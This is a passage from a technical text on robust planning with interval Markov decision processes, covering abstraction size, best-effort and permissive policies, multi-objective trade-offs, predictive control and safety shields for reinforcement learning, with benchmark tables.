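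Badings and Abate tested the method on a vehicle whose state is its two position coordinates, heading and speed. They divided the state space into 320,000 cells and let the steering sensitivity and the drag coefficient each lie between 0.8 and 0.9. The model had 354 million transitions, up from 205 million when both parameters were known, but the guarantee fell only from 0.996 to 0.995. All 10,000 simulated runs succeeded in both cases. When Badings and Abate widened the ranges to [0.7, 1.0], the intervals became so wide that the model was useless. A good guarantee for one range therefore gives little indication of how much wider the range can be.

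### Growth with dimension

With 20 cells along each axis, a two-dimensional system has 400 cells, a four-dimensional one 160,000 and a six-dimensional one 64 million. Halving the cell width in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64. The number of transitions can grow even faster, since each action in a cell may lead to many other cells. The satellite model has only 158,125 cells because four of its six axes are divided into five cells each.

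One remedy is to merge next states with similar values. For tasks with a deadline, Badings and colleagues (2023) work backwards from the last step. At each step, they sort the cells into bins by their current guarantees, for example 100 bins of one percentage point each, and give every cell the lowest guarantee in its bin. The resulting guarantees are slightly pessimistic but still valid. With 20,000 noise samples, the satellite's full model had 560 million transitions and did not fit into 64 GB of memory. The largest merged model they report had 63 million transitions and could be solved. With 3,200 samples, both the full and merged models fit in memory, and merging took about 20% longer overall.

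Engineers can also refine only the cells where the guarantee could improve substantially. They compute each cell's value twice, once with the worst-case transition probabilities and once with the best-case ones. If the two values are close, splitting the cell can gain little. For the slow robot on the line, the values are 0 and 1, and splitting that one cell raises the guarantee to 1. Every intermediate grid gives a valid guarantee, so the engineers can stop at any point. The benefit depends on the task. The car on the hill needs many steps to reach its goal, so small losses add up along the route, and *DARSY* used a quarter of a million cells for only two dimensions.

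Factored models exploit independence between coordinates. The drone's motion separates into three spatial axes, so Badings and colleagues (2023) compute which actions are available along each axis separately. If the noise is also independent across axes and the cells are boxes, the probability of reaching a cell is the product of one probability per axis. For one action in a six-dimensional system with 20 cells per axis, 6 × 20 × 20 = 2,400 intervals describe the transitions between all 64 million cells. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) build interval abstractions with this kind of structure. This structure saves memory, but value iteration still has to update a value for every cell. Parallel tools such as AMYTISS and IMPaCT reduce the time per cell but not the number of cells.

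For linear systems, engineers can also avoid the finite model and optimise the sequence of control inputs directly. SReachTools, a toolbox for reach-avoid tasks, does this with sampled noise. Badings and colleagues (2023) found it generally faster than building an interval MDP, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of samples, and it requires a convex safe region. Its sampling-based methods also fix all inputs in advance. On a docking task with strong noise, the interval policy kept the spacecraft closer to its course because it could react to each new position.

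## Choosing among policies that meet the specification

The algorithms so far return one policy with the best guaranteed probability. Another policy may have the same guarantee and do better whenever conditions are not at their worst. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers lay matting in the corridor, and new data narrow the probability of sliding there to between 0.05 and 0.10. The probability on the ramp is still exactly 0.10.

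| Route | Worst case | Slide probability 0.08 in the corridor | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ramp | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Robust value iteration gives both routes the value 0.90 and may return either, although the corridor is at least as good under every admissible slide probability.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that planning only for the worst case can be too cautious. Their example is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so assuming it always does the most harm may lead to a poor choice. The objection matters most when guarantees are low. If a coarse model gives every policy a guarantee of 0, worst-case planning ranks a good policy no higher than a useless one.

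### Breaking ties

One policy dominates another if it performs at least as well under every admissible model and strictly better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. With the matting in place, the corridor dominates the ramp. Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, provided that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. They find one as follows:

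1. Run robust value iteration and keep every policy that is optimal in the worst case.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest value under the most favourable probabilities.
3. If several remain, move nature's distribution at each state in a straight line from the worst case towards the best case. Keep the actions whose value rises fastest at the start.
4. If there are still ties, keep the actions whose value rises most slowly at the end of that line. They reach the same final value, so they were already higher just before it.

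If only one policy remains after step 2, no other policy can dominate it. A dominating policy would be at least as good in both the worst and the best case, so it would have remained too.

The tie-break does not lower the guaranteed value and adds little computation time. Abate and colleagues tested it on grids where a robot can slip as it moves. For each direction, the robot has two actions, one with a fixed slip probability and one with an interval of slip probabilities whose upper end equals the fixed value. PRISM tended to return whichever optimal action came first in the model file, and chose the better one in 21% to 90% of states, depending on the order. Adding step 2 raised this to 100%. On grids with 10,000 states, it increased the total time from about 50 seconds to between 54 and 61 seconds.

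A best-effort policy may not be the best one under realistic conditions. Suppose a third route has a slide probability between 0.02 and 0.10, so it also guarantees 0.90. Neither it nor the corridor dominates the other, because either one could have its best value while the other has its worst. Step 2 picks the third route, even if the engineers estimate its slide probability at 0.09 and the corridor's at 0.06. Engineers who trust their estimates can use them in step 2 instead of the best case. If a single policy remains, it is best-effort by the same argument.

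The theory covers discounted rewards, not temporal-logic specifications. The definitions of dominance and best-effort also make sense for the probability of satisfying a formula, but the algorithm would first have to merge end components, because otherwise it could treat waiting in the storeroom forever as optimal. Earlier work defines best-effort policies for stochastic games in which only the transition graph is known, but Abate and colleagues explain that its results do not apply to bounded sets of probabilities.

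### Trading some of the guarantee for a reward

Without the matting, the corridor guarantees 0.80 and the ramp 0.90, so engineers who want the corridor's advantages have to accept a lower guarantee. Suppose the corridor takes one minute and the ramp three. If the robot takes the corridor with probability $q$, its guarantee is $0.90-0.10q$ and its average crossing time is $3-2q$ minutes.

With a required level of 0.85, the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between the ramp and the faster route, and cross in two minutes on average. A deterministic policy would have to use the ramp every time. The Pareto curve consists of the combinations of guarantee and average time in which neither can improve without worsening the other. Here it is a straight line from 0.90 and three minutes to 0.80 and one minute, so each extra percentage point of guarantee adds 12 seconds to the average crossing time.

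Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, approximate such curves for probabilities of reaching targets and for expected total rewards. To test whether any policy can meet a list of required values, their algorithm gives each objective a weight and maximises the weighted sum by robust value iteration. If the best weighted sum is below that of the required values, no policy can meet them all. Otherwise, the algorithm records the policy and its values, then tries new weights until some mixture of the recorded policies meets the requirements. The final controller chooses among these policies at random.

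As printed, the algorithm evaluates all objectives under the transition probabilities that minimise their weighted sum, but other allowed probabilities may be worse for a single objective. Suppose an action leads to A or B, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the sum is the same for all allowed probabilities, so the algorithm could record 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, although the action guarantees only 0.2 for each. Engineers should therefore compute the final policy's worst case separately for each objective.

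In a test with a noisy robot among obstacles, Hahn and colleagues built an interval MDP with 204 states and picked three points on the curve:

| Required probability of reaching the target safely | Limit on expected distance |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 45 |
| 0.66 | 25 |

Lowering the required probability from 0.95 to 0.90 shortens the limit on distance by a tenth, and lowering it to 0.66 halves the limit. At 0.95 the robot detours through open space, at 0.66 it heads for a narrow gap between obstacles, and at 0.90 it chooses between these two kinds of route at random. The results of 500 simulations per policy were consistent with the bounds.

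### Rewards inside an accepting end component

For tasks that never end, a policy can sometimes pursue a reward while barely lowering the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification. Once a run is in an accepting end component, the policy can take any actions that keep it there for any finite time, as long as it keeps returning to the accepting states.

Suppose a robot must visit the kitchen infinitely often, receives a reward of 1 for each step at a workbench, and needs ten steps without reward to go to the kitchen and back. If all its moves are reliable, it satisfies the formula with probability 1 however long it works between trips. Its average reward per step is 0.91 if it works 100 steps between trips, and 0.999 if it works 10,000.

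With discounted rewards, such problems have no best policy, because postponing the first trip by one more step always earns a little more. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, maximise discounted reward among the policies that satisfy an LTL formula almost surely. They consider only deterministic memoryless policies on the product model. There are finitely many of these, so a best one exists.

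Their mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, contains two sets of flows through the product. One measures the discounted reward, and the other ensures that the run satisfies the formula with probability 1. A 0–1 variable for each state and action forces both sets of flows to use the same policy.

In one test, a robot had to repeatedly check on a baby, return to its charger, avoid a danger zone and notify an adult if it had disturbed the baby. The product had 1,140 states, and the program took less than 10 minutes. Running times are hard to predict. On a grid of 100 cells, raising the reward at the baby's cell from 10 to 50 increased the time from 46 seconds to 85 minutes.

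Kalagarla and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known. Under graph-preserving uncertainty, the same policies satisfy the formula almost surely in every admissible model, so only the reward would still depend on the transition probabilities.

### Keeping a set of allowed actions

Engineers may not know the reward when they compute the guarantee, or may expect it to change. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, therefore compute a permissive policy, which gives each state a set of allowed actions. Every way of selecting one allowed action per state must meet the required level under all admissible probabilities. Among such policies, they look for one that allows as many actions as possible.

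For the delivery robot, a required level of 0.80 allows both routes, while 0.85 allows only the ramp. This flexibility can weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee must hold for the worst selection. Allowing both routes guarantees only 0.80, although the ramp alone guarantees 0.90.

The search is another mixed-integer linear program. A variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_s$ is a lower bound on the worst-case probability of reaching the target $T$. The program maximises the sum of all $y_{s,a}$, with at least one allowed action per state, $x_s=1$ in $T$, and $x_s$ at least the required level in the starting state. For every other state, every action and every corner $p$ of the uncertainty set, it requires

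$$x_s\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,x_{s'}+M(1-y_{s,a}),$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If the action is allowed, the last term vanishes and $x_s$ cannot exceed the action's worst-case value. If it is not, the constraint has no effect.

A second encoding avoids listing the corners by using duality, as in PCTL verification, but now for nature's minimum. It introduces a free variable λ for each action and nonnegative variables $\mu(s')$ and $\kappa(s')$ for each next state, with $\lambda+\mu(s')-\kappa(s')\le x_{s'}$. One constraint then replaces those for all the corners:

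$$x_s\ \le\ \lambda+\sum_{s'}\big(\underline P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s')-\overline P(s,a,s')\,\kappa(s')\big)+M(1-y_{s,a}).$$

In the full program, an auxiliary variable also switches λ off for actions that are not allowed.

The table shows the largest instance of each benchmark. Each percentage is the share of available actions that remain allowed, counting only states with a choice.

| Benchmark | One policy | Permissive policy | Time for one policy | Corners | Duality |
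|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 26% | 99% | 0.04 s | 145 s | 4.3 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 33% | 97% | 0.04 s | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Obstacle navigation | 24% | 74% | 468 s | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| Warehouse | 50% | 99.98% | 10.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

The aircraft model has many next states per action, and duality reduced its 2.8 million constraints to about 60,000. Actions in the other models have few next states, so listing the corners was faster. The number of states is a poor guide to running time, since the vehicle model took the longest with only 567 states, while the obstacle model has 113,036.

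Huynh and colleagues define the guarantee for deterministic, memoryless selections. For a lower bound on reachability, it also covers a controller that randomises or changes its selection during a run, because some deterministic, memoryless selection is always among the worst. The method assumes that preprocessing has removed end components outside the target, since the program could otherwise allow the robot to wait in the storeroom forever. A set of actions per state also cannot express that the robot may wait, but only for a while.

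### Optimising while the system runs

Riccardi and colleagues use the same idea for continuous systems. In their interval model, an action stands for a small box of control inputs instead of a single input, and the intervals must cover every input in the box. While the system runs, model predictive control simulates a few steps ahead and picks the input in the current box that minimises a predicted cost. The guarantee holds for any input in the box, even if the predictions are poor, so the controller can apply any of them if the optimisation fails to find a solution.

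A larger box leaves more room to reduce the cost but widens the intervals. The table compares boxes of different sizes with single inputs, which have radius 0. Costs combine distance from the goal with control effort and are averages over 100 simulations.

| System | Radius of the box | Guarantee | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a steep hill | 0 | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 |
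| | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Point mass with controlled acceleration | 0 | 0.999 | 141.2 |
| | 0.1 | 0.992 | 137.5 |
| | 0.5 | 0.898 | 124.8 |
| Steered car among obstacles | 0 | 0.997 | 1,770.7 |
| | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,729.7 |
| | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909.2 |

For the car on the hill, cost fell by 53%, while the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification fell by less than half a percentage point. The baseline policy ignores cost, so breaking ties by cost might have achieved part of this reduction. For the point mass, cost fell by 12% and the guarantee by ten percentage points. For the steered car, a slightly larger box made the guarantee collapse and raised the cost, so engineers have to try several sizes. The online optimisation takes about seven seconds per step for the car on the hill.

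### Restricting an agent while it learns

A learning agent tries actions whose effects it does not yet know. A shield restricts the agent to actions, or random choices of actions, that keep a required level of safety attainable. A permissive policy could serve as a shield, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such shields overly conservative. Their shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of failure the agent is still allowed.

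Suppose the robot must make two crossings in a row and succeed with probability at least 0.70. Using the corridor twice guarantees only 0.64, but using each route once guarantees 0.72. A permissive policy has to fix in advance which crossing may use the corridor. A budget leaves that choice to the robot, which starts with 0.30. If it takes the corridor first, it fails with probability up to 0.20, and the budget $b$ for the second crossing must satisfy

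$$0.20+0.80\,b\le 0.30,\qquad\text{so } b\le 0.125.$$

Choosing the corridor with certainty is now too risky, but the robot can take the ramp, or choose at random and take the corridor a quarter of the time. If the robot takes the ramp first, the remaining budget is about 0.22, which is enough for the corridor.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the required level in the worst case. They also prove that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns as much reward, up to an error that disappears when the worst-case values are exact. The results cover safety formulas, whose violations always occur within finitely many steps.

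In their experiments, they first sampled every state and action in a simulator, built an interval model with 95% confidence, and then let the agent learn behind the shield. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. As the number of samples grew towards 20,000 per state and action, the agent's reward approached what it earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents using shields built from point estimates often earned more but frequently fell below the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 runs for each of three random seeds, so the main evidence that the robust shields are safe is the proof.

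*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds the interval model from a fixed data set before learning starts. Without a simulator or existing data, the agent has to collect the data itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shield based on almost no data and recomputes it every 1,000 episodes from what the agent has seen. It assumes the transition graph is known.

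If an action leads to an accident with probability between 0.10 and 0.30, and the limit is 0.20, a robust shield blocks it. The agent then never tries the action, so it can't learn whether the true risk is as low as 0.10. An optimistic shield would use the lower bound and allow the action. Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield by default, but on 5% of steps they let the agent ignore it and pick any action at random, so safety isn't guaranteed during training.

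The trained policy does not have one either. The shield normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, but it does not count risk the agent has already taken. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest to the safest one. The default intervals are the Bayesian ones from robust anytime learning, which have no confidence level. On the aircraft benchmark, the final policies were unsafe in about 8% of runs. The agent had explored one imperfect route thoroughly, so the shield rated it safer than routes with little data and kept the agent on it.

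The length of the shield's lookahead strongly affects how much reward the agent gives up to stay safe. In one test, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with more reward, each 100 steps long. In another, it collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Two roads: reward | Unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
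| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the agent earned 30.35 near the gravity well and crashed in 99.2% of runs. With a shield given the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% of runs were unsafe. With a shield that had to learn the probabilities, it was about as safe but earned less than half that reward.
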